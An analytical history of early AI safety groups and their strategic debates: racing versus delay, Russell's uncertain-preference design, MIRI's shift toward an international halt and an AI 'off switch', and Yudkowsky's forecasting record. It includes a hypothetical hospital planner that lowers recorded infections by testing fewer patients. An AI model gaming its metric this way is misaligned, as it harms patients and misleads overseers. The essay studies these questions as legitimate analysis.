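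The case for delay also depends on how dangerous it is to wait. Humanity runs some risk of catastrophe every year, and a separate, one-off risk when superintelligence arrives. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk, so it is worthwhile only if it makes the arrival of superintelligence safer by more than that. Bostrom judged the risk of waiting to be comparatively low. Kenzi Amodei, whose objections Grace published with her summary, was less sure. Nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations, which suggests that something may usually destroy a civilisation before it spreads through space. A hostile superintelligence is a poor explanation, because it would probably spread through space itself, so the greater danger may come before AI. *Differential technological development: Some early thinking* describes a simple model, based on survey results,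 in which faster AI progress could easily reduce humanity's total exposure to the most extreme risks, but changing a few very uncertain estimates can reverse the result.

*Superintelligence* also contains an argument for starting AI research sooner, which a teaching handout, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, sets out in steps. The argument begins with the premise that society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way. It then holds that an effort that starts early will take longer, because it starts with less advanced tools, and so will give society more time to prepare. The first step is the weak one, because most people may ignore the research until it is close to succeeding. An early start would then bring the danger forward without adding much preparation.

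Bostrom worried about competition as well as speed. If several projects are close to building a superintelligence and the first to succeed gains enormously, each has a reason to neglect safety in order to win. Grace's *Superintelligence 28* (2015) adds that a team that ignores safety may gain nothing of value by winning, so competition should reduce precautions but not necessarily eliminate them. Bostrom wanted the projects to collaborate, which he expected to improve safety, slow progress, reduce conflict and divide the benefits more fairly. Sharing the benefits might also be easier than it sounds, because extra wealth is usually worth less to people who are already rich.

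Bostrom thought rivals should agree early, while none of them knew who would gain most, but he recognised that few people would take the matter seriously yet. In the meantime he proposed a "common good principle", that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He also thought an international project might need such tight security that it would be almost completely isolated. The policy researcher Miles Brundage replied that such a secretive project makes less sense if building AI is a long, gradual process. He also doubted that developers must always trade safety against performance, since customers may prefer companies that behave well. One member of the reading group expected everyone to support the common good principle until somebody gained an advantage. That objection is hard to answer because the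 principle has no means of enforcement.

The last chapter of Bostrom's book is about what to work on first. He described a discovery as getting an answer earlier than people otherwise would. Many questions in mathematics and philosophy can wait, but answers about AI safety are useful only if they arrive in time. According to Grace's *Superintelligence 29* (2015), one of his two main recommendations was strategic analysis, including the search for "crucial considerations", ideas that could show a helpful-looking plan to be harmful. The other was to build a capable group of supporters and donors who could respond to new information. He also suggested technical safety research and better practices among AI researchers. MIRI, by contrast, had put technical research first the year before.

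Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research, thought it was too early for AI safety research and compared it to working on overpopulation on Mars. A member of the reading group replied that people would easily notice overcrowding on Mars, but might not notice when useful safety research became possible, or might notice too late.

### The 2015 open letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also had a broad remit. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, described it in 2015 as a volunteer-run body working "to mitigate existential risks to humanity". After its conference in Puerto Rico that January, FLI published an open letter on AI. According to Galef's (2015) summary for FLI, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, the letter called on researchers to study how to make AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable.

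More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers initially signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They included all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, Microsoft's research director Eric Horvitz, and Tom Dietterich, then president of the field's main scientific society, as well as Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. The letter now has 11,251 signatures. People with very different views could sign it because signing didn't require them to agree on when AGI would arrive or whether it might kill everyone, or to stop building anything.

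When Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015) reprinted the letter in *AI Magazine*, they said the research should range from economics, law and philosophy to computer security and AI itself. The accompanying research priorities document (2015) gave many examples in an explicitly incomplete list. It had four main topics for computer scientists. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification, and validity means making sure that a system that meets its specification doesn't still behave badly. The hospital planner in the first section fails on validity, because it behaves badly while doing exactly what its makers specified. Security means protecting a system from tampering by outsiders, and control means being able to correct a system that is already running.

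Within days, on 15 January, Elon Musk announced a gift of $10 million. Galef (2015) wrote in *January 2015 Newsletter* that it would pay for a global research programme to keep AI beneficial. That summer FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams. About a quarter of this went to FHI's researchers, so a good part of the money went to people who already worked on the subject.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had aims close to FHI's. Its founders wanted Cambridge academics from many subjects to study the technological dangers that could end civilisation, including AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology, and find ways to reduce them. All three founders signed the 2015 letter, as did several of the centre's advisers, including Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking.

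### Russell's alternative to the standard model

Stuart Russell, who founded CHAI in 2016, wanted to change what AI researchers were trying to build. In a 2014 passage that Nielsen quotes, Russell wrote that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, and that such regulation seemed "both infeasible and misdirected". He thought researchers should aim for intelligence that is provably aligned with human values, rather than pure intelligence. He compared this to nuclear fusion, where researchers treat containment as part of their work.

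Russell later used the term "standard model" for the usual approach to AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. If the objective is slightly wrong, a more capable machine does more damage. Russell had helped teach this approach to a generation of students through *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which he co-wrote and which *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) calls the standard textbook.

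In Russell's alternative, the machine aims only to satisfy people's preferences, but it starts out unsure what these are and learns about them from what people do. Russell said that having designers specify the values "would probably be a disaster", in a statement quoted in Popular Science's *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots That Can Learn Human Values*.

Uncertainty about what people want can give a machine a reason to ask them before acting. Suppose the hospital planner could reduce recorded infections by testing fewer patients. It assigns a 90% probability to the staff wanting lower recorded numbers, which would make the plan worth 10 points, and a 10% probability to the staff wanting healthier patients, which would make it worth minus 200. On average the plan loses 11 points. If asking the staff uses up one point, then asking first and acting on the answer gains 8 points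 on average, so the planner asks. A planner with recorded infections as its fixed objective would go ahead and score the plan at 10 points. CHAI's researchers later used a simple game to study how the same reasoning can give a machine a reason to let people switch it off.

The protection disappears if the machine becomes certain of something false. Russell acknowledged at the launch that people have very different values and are far from perfect at putting them into practice. A nurse who skips washing her hands on a busy night doesn't want her patients to fall ill, and a machine that learns from her behaviour has to account for that. If its makers give it the wrong account of how behaviour reflects preferences, watching more people may only make it more certain of a false conclusion. Yudkowsky's 2001 design for a Friendly AI had a similar weakness.

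CHAI took this problem to mainstream computer scientists. Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the centre, mainly to establish AI safety as a research field and make it easier for researchers to learn about. The co-investigators were established academics at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan, including the robotics researchers Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, as reported in TerraSwarm's *PI Pieter Abeel Co-Principal Investigator for New Center for Human-Compatible Aritificial Intelligence* (2016).

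### How the four groups compared

None of the four planned to build an advanced AI itself. They differed more in whom they hoped to persuade.

| Group | Build AI, advise its builders or change policy? | Whom did it address? | Did it ask for AI to go slower? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Advise builders and, increasingly, governments | Academics, policymakers, donors, AI researchers | No general call, though Bostrom thought faster hardware was probably bad |
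| CSER | Study the risks and advise on reducing them | Academics and policymakers | No; its founders backed the 2015 letter |
| FLI | Pay for safety research | AI researchers and the public | Not in the 2015 letter |
| CHAI | Give builders a safer way to design AI | AI researchers and students | No; Russell had rejected regulation of basic research |

FHI moved furthest towards policy. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020), which FHI researchers first drafted in 2016, discusses what governments should aim for if superintelligence becomes possible. Bostrom and Russell had both doubted that broad restrictions on research or technology would work. FLI and CHAI also had a practical reason not to call for a slowdown. They needed the help of AI researchers, few of whom would have signed a letter asking them to slow their own work.

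## Whether to solve alignment first or to slow AI down

People who fear that someone will build a catastrophic AI can try to learn how to build a safe one first, or try to stop or slow AI development. For two decades the early organisations mostly chose the first option, though some people argued against it almost from the start. Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, dates his objections to 2004, when the Singularity Institute was four years old. MIRI began campaigning for a halt in 2023, and much of the remaining disagreement is about whether it could usefully have done so earlier.

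The two strategies are compatible in principle, because slowing AI down would give researchers more time to solve alignment. In practice they compete for the same money and staff, and an organisation that plans to build a powerful AI is in a weak position to ask others not to build one.

### The case for solving alignment first

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted strategies by how many people must cooperate for them to work. A local strategy needs one group with enough talent and money. A majoritarian strategy needs most people to cooperate, and a unanimous one fails if a single capable group refuses. He thought that speeding up a good technology was a local task, that slowing down a dangerous one took a majority, and that giving one up completely tended to require unanimity, which he considered impossible. He accepted that political movements sometimes win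 after decades of work, but thought it vastly easier to raise a hundred million dollars than to change the politics of the whole world.

A local strategy for AI makes sense only if one group's success can protect everyone else. Yudkowsky thought it could, because he expected AI to improve in sharp jumps. The first AI to cross some threshold would then pull so far ahead that the future would depend on its goals alone. Somebody would have to get Friendly AI right on the first try, but one success would be enough. He admitted he couldn't calculate how likely such jumps were. He thought the same research would still help people make most AIs Friendly if the jumps didn't happen.

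The case also depends on what superintelligence requires. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who replied to Wei Dai's post, thinks it needs ideas more than computing power, and that people are already finding the ideas. A government can locate a large data centre but can't easily stop people from thinking, so on this view a ban would only delay superintelligence. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 2022, in remarks quoted in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). He wrote that the necessary chips are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. He expected five other groups to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading group could. If DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, he thought Facebook's laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

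Grace summarises another objection to calls for delay, from the blogger Scott Alexander. Safety advocates have most influence in the United States and over the companies that already sympathise with them, so they may mostly slow down the careful developers and leave the reckless ones in front. They would also antagonise AI researchers, whose goodwill they need if anyone is to use their safety work.

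Carl Shulman, a researcher in the same circle, gave another reason to prefer a small team. He wrote in about 2011 that one of its main purposes would be to keep the option of abandoning any design it couldn't show to be safe. A company with investors and rivals would find that harder.

### Making people cleverer instead

In 2004, Wei Dai suggested that the institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and by exploring other routes to greater intelligence. He mentioned studying human cognition and planning for "intelligence amplification" (using technology to make people more intelligent). The hope was that cleverer people would have a better chance of building a safe AI, or of seeing that they shouldn't build one yet.

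Yudkowsky had considered this route at the start of his career and rejected it, mainly because he didn't expect it to arrive in time. His 2008 chapter discusses the extreme case of scanning a person's brain into a computer and then upgrading it. Running the scan would take more computing power than the brain has, and upgrading it would take a detailed understanding of how the brain works. Anyone with both could probably have built an AI already. He compared this to making a large aircraft by enlarging a bird, which is harder than building the aircraft because the engineer has to understand flight anyway and must also keep the bird alive.

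Milder enhancement might come sooner, but Yudkowsky thought it would achieve little, because instead of raising an average person's IQ to 140, somebody could recruit a very intelligent person who already exists. He also expected trouble from regulators and worried that a greatly altered mind might go mad.

Yudkowsky then argued against waiting for enhanced people. If AI is much harder to build than enhanced people are, he reasoned, enhanced people will arrive first anyway, and work on Friendly AI will have done no harm. If AI is easier, waiting could be fatal. Holding off on Friendly AI helps only if the difficulty of building AI falls in a narrow range between these two cases. He was not very confident in this view and wrote that he might "switch jobs" if someone found a safer and easier way to enhance people.

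The argument's weak point is its assumption that Friendly AI research does no harm in the meantime. In a forum exchange in about 2013, Wei Dai said that MIRI's work was bringing AI closer and leaving less time for human enhancement. One participant wasn't convinced, because MIRI's research seemed much more relevant to keeping an AI's goals stable than to making it more capable. If Wei Dai was right, holding back helps in a much wider range of cases than Yudkowsky thought.

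By then Wei Dai had made his proposal more definite. He suggested using cloning or embryo selection to produce many people as gifted as the mathematician John von Neumann, and trying to delay all significant AI projects until they had grown up. He thought that even if the effort went wrong, the future would at least be more likely to reflect some human values. Justin Shovelain, another member of the community, had independently circulated a document with a similar argument, and Wei Dai understood that most of its two dozen or so readers agreed with it or nearly did.

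Nobody has a good explanation of why the idea then faded. Wei Dai suspects that people deferred to Yudkowsky's optimism about building Friendly AI, though he has no direct evidence. One commenter on his 2025 post remembers telling people that human enhancement needed money and staff, and being told that MIRI was surely already working on it.

### Wei Dai's five premises

Wei Dai argues that MIRI's old plan was bad even if alignment was technically easy. He gives five reasons, all of which he thinks people could have seen at the time. He therefore rejects the usual defence of the plan, that nobody could have known how hard alignment would be.

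To build an AI that acts for everyone's good, its designers need a theory of what makes something good, and Yudkowsky had worked out his own. Wei Dai thinks nobody should build a controversial theory into a powerful AI against a deadline, especially if most professional philosophers reject it. A commenter objected that a whole profession can be wrong, but conceded most of Wei Dai's point, that it is easier to be sure other people are mistaken than to be sure of one's own alternative.

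His next premise is that some safety problems are "illegible", meaning hidden flaws that a small team could easily miss. However careful the team was, it could never have good enough reason to be confident that it had found them all. A team willing to switch its AI on would therefore be reckless, while a cautious team would never switch it on and the plan would achieve nothing.

Wei Dai supports this with an example from cryptography. Researchers publish proofs that an encryption method is secure, and a whole field of experts has good reason to look for mistakes in them, yet someone occasionally discovers years later that a proof relied on a false assumption. A small group working quickly and in secret on a much less understood problem should expect to do worse. Wei Dai would be more comfortable if thousands of leading researchers had scrutinised the design for years or decades, but MIRI's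 plan did not allow for that.

One commenter replied that experts do manage to build fairly secure systems, and that other people's overconfidence doesn't prove that a careful expert can never know when a design is safe. Shulman's argument for a small team is only a partial answer, because a team that can stop is less likely to cause a disaster but still has no way of knowing when it is safe to go ahead. If it stopped, its work could still be of some use to others, but only if it published the results.

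The third premise is that if the plan had worked, a few people would at some point have had the power to change or destroy the world. The fourth is that most of humanity wouldn't have trusted MIRI with that power if asked. Wei Dai compares this with the recent *Statement on Superintelligence*, which opposes building superintelligence without strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

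Byrnes accepts that all of these are serious faults, but he thinks that every realistic alternative shares them. If governments set up a large international AI project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, it would still have to choose an ethical theory, and it would probably overlook the hidden problems too. Its senior staff would be close to enormous power, and it would expose the whole world to a danger that most people hadn't accepted. If it waited for everyone's agreement, someone else would build the AI first. Byrnes described his reply as roughly 75% his honest opinion and 25% devil's advocacy. The reply depends on his belief that somebody will eventually build superintelligence whatever anyone does, because "nobody builds it" is the one alternative without these faults.

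Wei Dai's last premise is that the plan predictably encouraged others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and drew attention and money away from people who wanted a pause. Byrnes separates the plan to build an AI from the publicity about AI's dangers. He doubts that DeepMind's founders were trying to beat MIRI, and guesses that they expected MIRI to fail. He thinks the publicity probably sped AI up but also helped create the field of alignment research. Wei Dai himself had asked for more publicity in 2004. Wei Dai's post gives no evidence that MIRI made it harder to campaign for a pause, and another commenter asked for some.

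Byrnes is also sceptical about human enhancement. He thinks that existing geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, so a world with more of them might reach the same disaster sooner. To him, very intelligent people don't seem to judge the risk much better than others do. Parents might one day be able to select for good judgement as well, but the science doesn't exist yet, and he sees no reason to expect many to choose it.

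Others still think enhancing human intelligence would help. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) argues that it would probably lower the risk of extinction, partly because Yudkowsky now recommends it as a way out if the world manages to delay AGI. *HIA and X-risk part 2* collects reasons why it might do harm, some of which tsvibt finds troubling.

After rereading the old discussions, Oliver Habryka was more convinced that there had been a real strategic debate. He thinks the alternatives to building a Friendly AI, including human enhancement, now look much more promising. He gives Wei Dai some credit for seeing this early but doesn't blame Yudkowsky much, because Yudkowsky was so tentative in 2008. He also thinks Shulman's prediction came true when MIRI tried a line of secret research, saw that it wasn't working and stopped. Wei Dai, however, thinks Yudkowsky was overconfident about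 his philosophy, and that MIRI might well have destroyed the world itself if Yudkowsky's designs had come closer to working.

### Why so few people considered slowing down

In December 2022, Grace wrote that the AI safety community had hardly considered slowing AI down. She found this odd in people who had spent fifteen years trying to design a godlike, perfectly good machine. In her view, they put huge effort into alignment despite its great difficulty, but treated the difficulty of political coordination as a reason to give up. She acknowledged that some people were discussing related ideas, such as favouring safer lines of research or coordinating a pause later, but thought they were neglecting direct efforts to slow AI down now.

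Some of the motives she had come across were personal. People hoped advanced AI would arrive soon enough to save their own lives, disliked sounding like opponents of technology, or found the creation of a mind too interesting to give up. Many thought slowing AI down meant either sabotage or a perfect world treaty, when it could also mean persuading researchers to work on something else, restricting chip supply, or agreeing in advance on when a laboratory should stop.

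Grace also disputed the belief that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease kills about 500,000 people a year. Geneticists organised a moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Many countries have avoided human cloning without a treaty. Neglect can be just as effective. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of penicillin in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. These examples show that economic incentives are weaker than people often assume, but not that restraint would hold for a technology that many companies and armies want, when a single failure might cause a catastrophe.

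Her most detailed argument is about arms races. She imagines two players who each decide whether to build. A player gives up one unit to build, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. In a second version, if either player builds, both lose everything. In a third, there is a 50% chance of this happening. The table gives the average result for one player.

| Who builds | Ordinary arms race | Certain disaster | 50% chance of disaster |
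|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the other player | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both | −1 | −11 | −6 |

Building is always the better choice in the ordinary arms race and always the worse one when disaster is certain. At a 50% chance of disaster, each player does best by copying the other, so both can refrain if each trusts the other to do the same. With these numbers, the game remains an ordinary arms race until the chance of disaster reaches 45%. The median researcher in the survey Grace cites puts the chance of human extinction far lower, at 5–10%. But the model treats extinction as no worse than losing the race. If extinction is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to about 8%.

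Grace calls her numbers made up, and uses them only to show that having a rival doesn't settle whether to race. In a more elaborate model, each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of the benefit of one side's safety work reaches the other. In one case she tried, with a reckless opponent and only a 7% chance that an unaligned AI would cause doom, the better choice was still to put everything into safety and let the opponent win, because making the AI safer mattered more than which side controlled it. This result depends on the opponent using the safety work, which people who favour racing doubt.

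Even a short delay seemed valuable to Grace, because in an extra year safety researchers could continue their work, relations between countries could improve and public opinion could change. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* claims that people who want to slow AI down can't explain why going slower would lead to more careful decisions, apart from Yudkowsky's plan to wait for cleverer humans. That is unfair to Grace, who gave several ways time might help. But she showed only that people could use the time well, and a delay in which companies just built larger data centres might make matters worse. She mentioned other reasons to prefer speed, for example that steady progress now could prevent a sudden jump later, but thought these considerations could turn out to favour either speed or delay. She tentatively guessed that some effort to slow AI down would be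 worthwhile.

### MIRI's change of strategy

Within about a year of Grace's essay, MIRI had made policy and public communication its main priorities. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) attributes this to staff becoming more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

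MIRI had been growing more pessimistic for several years. By the end of 2020 it had concluded that the research programme it began in 2017 had largely failed, and it thought most other alignment researchers were avoiding the hardest parts of the problem. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then impressed some of its staff more than they had expected, and in 2023 most of its researchers thought AGI was less than ten years away.

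MIRI's new hope came from the public. In March 2023 TIME published Yudkowsky's essay calling for a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development, and it was the magazine's most-read page for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, attended a US Senate forum that the majority leader opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. Even so, MIRI thought its policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, though more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

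In his TIME essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) wanted governments to shut down all the large clusters of chips on which companies train their most powerful systems, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He was tempted to exempt AIs trained only on problems in biology, but would drop that exemption if it complicated an agreement. If governments weren't ready for a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the laws and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decided to.

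MIRI wants the halt to be temporary, and would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should enhance their own intelligence before trying to align one, perhaps by copying human minds into computers. Wei Dai had proposed something similar more than a decade earlier. MIRI changed its mind largely because alignment looked too hard, whereas Wei Dai thinks the old plan was wrong even if alignment is easy.

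That difference matters if alignment research starts to go well. A reader of MIRI's announcement worried that even apparent progress would damage MIRI's credibility so badly that nobody would listen to its other warnings. Someone replying in MIRI's defence conceded that the case for government intervention would be much weaker without the premise that researchers won't solve alignment in time. They added that MIRI should say what it believed and lose influence if it proved wrong.

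The announcement also contains a dissent by Lisa Thiergart, who had commented on its draft. She supported a short-term push for regulation but thought MIRI's real advantage was in research, which it should keep doing on a substantial scale. She wanted MIRI to work on safety standards, including how regulators could measure whether a system was dangerous. She thought scientific evidence aimed at government advisers and AI laboratories would be more useful than philosophical arguments aimed at the public, and she expected little substantial regulation within one to three years.

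Another reader, who thought MIRI was giving up on research too early, estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they thought carried light, before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. A field may therefore stall because its concepts are wrong, even if its problem is solvable. That is a fair reason to fund more independent researchers, but it is no guide to how long a breakthrough would take.

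In December 2024 MIRI reported that it was setting up several new teams to carry out the strategy. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, no matter which company or country built it. In 2026 MIRI was still campaigning for a halt. Habryka describes the international ban as the pivotal act that MIRI now has in mind, although the ones it had in mind earlier needed a powerful AI to carry them out.

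### A halt and a slower pace

Grace used "slowing down" for measures of very different strength. It could mean slower progress overall, for example if funding for AI fell. It could also mean stopping particular kinds of work until researchers were highly confident that the work was safe, which might rule out some systems permanently. MIRI's proposal goes further, because it would stop all progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

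A slowdown would let companies keep building more capable systems but leave more time for checks. The halt MIRI proposes would stop that work until scientists understand such systems far better and governments can keep them away from reckless users. A handful of leading companies could agree to slow down, whereas a halt would need the cooperation of every country able to host a large project. But a slowdown helps only if safety research can catch up in the time gained, which MIRI doubts. It also suits companies that are already ahead, provided their rivals slow down too.

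### Whether delay was feasible before 2023

Byrnes and Wei Dai agree that MIRI's old plan was dangerous, but disagree about whether there was a better option. A reckless attempt to make superintelligence safe might have been the best choice if somebody was bound to build it within a few decades, but it was a mistake if people could have delayed it by a generation.

In 2023, people who had never studied AI took the danger more seriously than MIRI expected, which may mean that they would have listened earlier if anyone had asked them. MIRI had mostly addressed technical audiences until then. Grace, who talked to many Uber drivers before the pandemic, couldn't remember ever having trouble discussing AI risk with strangers, some of whom were fairly worried themselves. But discussing a danger takes much less commitment than voting for a ban despite its drawbacks, and the public mood changed only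 after millions of people had used ChatGPT. Polls that asked the same questions about AI before and after its release would help to show whether the public was already receptive or became so because of ChatGPT.

Hardware has turned out to favour delay more than Yudkowsky expected in 2008. Companies train the most powerful systems on large clusters of specialised chips, which inspectors could find. But in 2004 or 2013 there were few such clusters, and hardly anyone knew they would matter so much. Their importance may also be temporary. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling quickly, small groups will eventually manage without large clusters, and Byrnes will have been right that ideas are what count. If it falls slowly, a ban could last much longer than he thinks.

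The history of other technologies can also help, particularly cases where people held back before any disaster had occurred. The moratorium on recombinant DNA is one, but it covered a small group of scientists for a limited time. A closer precedent would be rival powers giving up a profitable technology for decades because of a danger nobody had yet seen, but Grace's list has no clear case of this.

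On this evidence, a worldwide halt was probably out of reach before 2023. Wei Dai's original suggestion, in 2004, was much smaller. He asked the institute to spend more of its effort warning people and studying how to raise human intelligence, both of which it could have done without anyone else's agreement.

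## When researchers expected advanced AI, and how the dates turned out

The choice between trying to solve alignment before AGI arrives and trying to delay AGI depends partly on how far away AGI is. A research programme that needs thirty years is worth starting if AGI is fifty years away, but close to useless if AGI is five years away. Yet the early organisations seldom published careful forecasts. Many of their dates come from mailing lists, plans and passing remarks, and some refer to milestones other than AGI.

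The oldest texts usually refer to the "Singularity", which *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) defined as the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. That is closer to superintelligence than to AGI. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea, said in 1993 that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, and he kept to that range in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010).

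### Yudkowsky's early dates

In October 1997, Yudkowsky (1997) told a mailing list that the most probable year was 2008. He admitted that this came from his oddest method yet. He believed the expected date had been 2035 in 1980 and 2020 in 1995, so it was moving a year earlier each year. If that continued, the expected date and the current date would meet halfway between 2007 and 2008.

Yudkowsky was working from memory, because he had lent out his books. The 2035 figure came from a calculation by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Yudkowsky thought dated from about 1980 but possibly from 1984. Using 1984, the same method gives about 2006. He found the line through these two half-remembered points "strangely compelling", though it is weak evidence.

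Hal Finney, another member of the list, objected that the Singularity always seems to stay 20 to 30 years away, as AI had since the 1950s. He suspected that people predict wonders at that distance because nobody can see that far ahead. Yudkowsky replied that the old forecasts had been wildly optimistic, whereas he was extrapolating from past progress. He also pointed out that his own date, 2008, was not that far away.

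Some of Yudkowsky's other dates were goals. In September 1999, he gave 2020 as the date by which other AI researchers would succeed if he wasn't running things, and said he would like to have it done by 2005. *The Plan to Singularity* set a target of 2010, preferably 2005, and explicitly said this was not the most likely date. 2010 was his estimate of the deadline for beating nanotechnology (atom-by-atom manufacturing), which he thought could wipe out humanity in a war. People have since unfairly quoted 2005 as his forecast. In about 2001, he wrote that he would have a reasonable chance of meeting that date if somebody gave him $100 million a year.

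The dates became real forecasts once the Singularity Institute existed. The original plan had relied on volunteers and a new AI industry to do much of the work. In a note added after July 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that a private research team might manage with fewer resources, because he now understood the design of a self-improving AI better. In 2001, the institute forecast that its AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". In a mailing-list reply early that year, the writer, apparently Yudkowsky, called 2025 "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date.

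In January 2002, Yudkowsky (2002) estimated that smarter-than-human AI would arrive between 2005 and 2020, and more likely between 2008 and 2015. He later explained that the narrower range was his real guess, and that he had moved both ends outwards until an earlier or later date seemed unlikely. 2020 passed without a smarter-than-human AI. The miss is more serious because he had meant the wide range to cover nearly every date he found plausible.

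Yudkowsky has since disavowed his writing from those years. By May 2006, he thought popular futurism was so bad that repairing it would take his whole life, and that he had more important things to do (Yudkowsky, 2006).

### Garfinkel's review of the record

The fullest published criticism of these forecasts is by Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI policy. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) responds to an essay in which Yudkowsky presented human extinction from AI as nearly certain. Garfinkel argued that people should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is clever and has thought about the subject for a long time. He supported this with six examples, which he called cherry-picked. He expected a complete review to reflect better on Yudkowsky, and thought there was about a 50% chance that he would want to correct something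 in his own post.

Garfinkel regarded two of the examples as clear failures. One was the forecast of AI by about 2010. The other was a forecast from 1999 or earlier that nanotechnology would arrive suddenly, "no later than 2010", and would cause human extinction by default. As Garfinkel understands it, this fear was a large part of the reason for founding the institute. That would explain the founders' hurry, since they thought anyone would survive nanotechnology only if superintelligence came first. Yudkowsky was only about twenty at the time, but Garfinkel thought the case still mattered because it closely resembled Yudkowsky's later view of AI.

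A third example comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how AI would arrive. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement having a few deep insights and writing an AI that could reprogram itself, without needing much computing power. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data. Garfinkel thinks the following decade fitted Hanson's side better, although Hanson had also praised Cyc, an AI project that now looks like a dead end.

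One of Yudkowsky's reasons was that the human genome fits into less than a gigabyte, so the design of a mind can't be very long. Garfinkel accepts that a fairly short program might be enough, but points out that running or training it could still take enormous computing power. This matters for dates because if AGI needs only a few insights, it could arrive in almost any year with little warning, whereas if it needs huge computers, forecasters can at least track the growth in computing power.

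When Hanson raised the possibility of the economy growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky said this didn't sound right, except perhaps at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected some years of work before the AI reached a critical point. Garfinkel quotes this reply in a footnote and still considers the prediction extreme.

The remaining examples have little to do with dates. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's arguments in the early 2010s had too many gaps to justify his estimate of a roughly 50% chance of doom. He also thought Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on "coherence arguments", which use the mathematics of rational choice to predict how advanced AIs will behave. In his view, Yudkowsky had also never publicly reckoned with his mixed record.

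After a long discussion, Garfinkel conceded that he hadn't adequately defended his main claim about whom to trust. He said he had picked the examples that came to mind first, and that he might drop the one about coherence arguments. But he still saw a substantial bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. When one commenter compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly school essay, Garfinkel replied that teenagers who write such essays don't usually go on to found an organisation and spend years working on them.

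The AI researcher Richard Ngo made the main reply. He thought Yudkowsky probably was overconfident, but that a mixed record came with working on something new, and that people with better records had mostly avoided making big claims. Ngo would correct for the overconfidence and then give Yudkowsky's general view a good deal of weight, because he thought most decisions depend more on noticing the right considerations than on exact probabilities. He thought that even doubling or halving a probability would rarely change a decision about a grant.

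Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disagreed. He argued that someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone should value work to prevent extinction by pandemic at one ten-thousandth of what it would otherwise be worth, while someone who puts the chance below 50% should discount it by less than half. Ngo answered that Shah was taking one number from Yudkowsky's worldview and ignoring the rest, including Yudkowsky's belief that money could do little about AI.

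Ngo's point is a good reason to read Yudkowsky, but little reason to trust his dates. As Garfinkel says, the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Noticing before others that AGI would be dangerous takes a different skill from predicting when it will come, and Yudkowsky's early record of predicting dates is poor.

### From "30 years from now" to nine

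The phrase "30 years from now" in the 2013 strategy conversation is hardly a forecast, although it looks like a much longer timeline. In the transcript that MIRI published, Yudkowsky uses it in passing about an imaginary AGI project and gives no probability. Dario Amodei's only date is also part of a hypothetical. He supposes that Google might, in 10 or 20 years, build a vision system about as good as the human visual cortex, and asks whether it would be safe to put one inside a Friendly AI.

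In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that a distant date for AGI was no reason to wait. He answered people who said it was too far off for useful work by pointing to several papers that set out work people could already do. He thought people hesitate mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish. He noted that a student alone in a room reacts to signs of a fire 75% of the time, because there is nobody to look foolish in front of.

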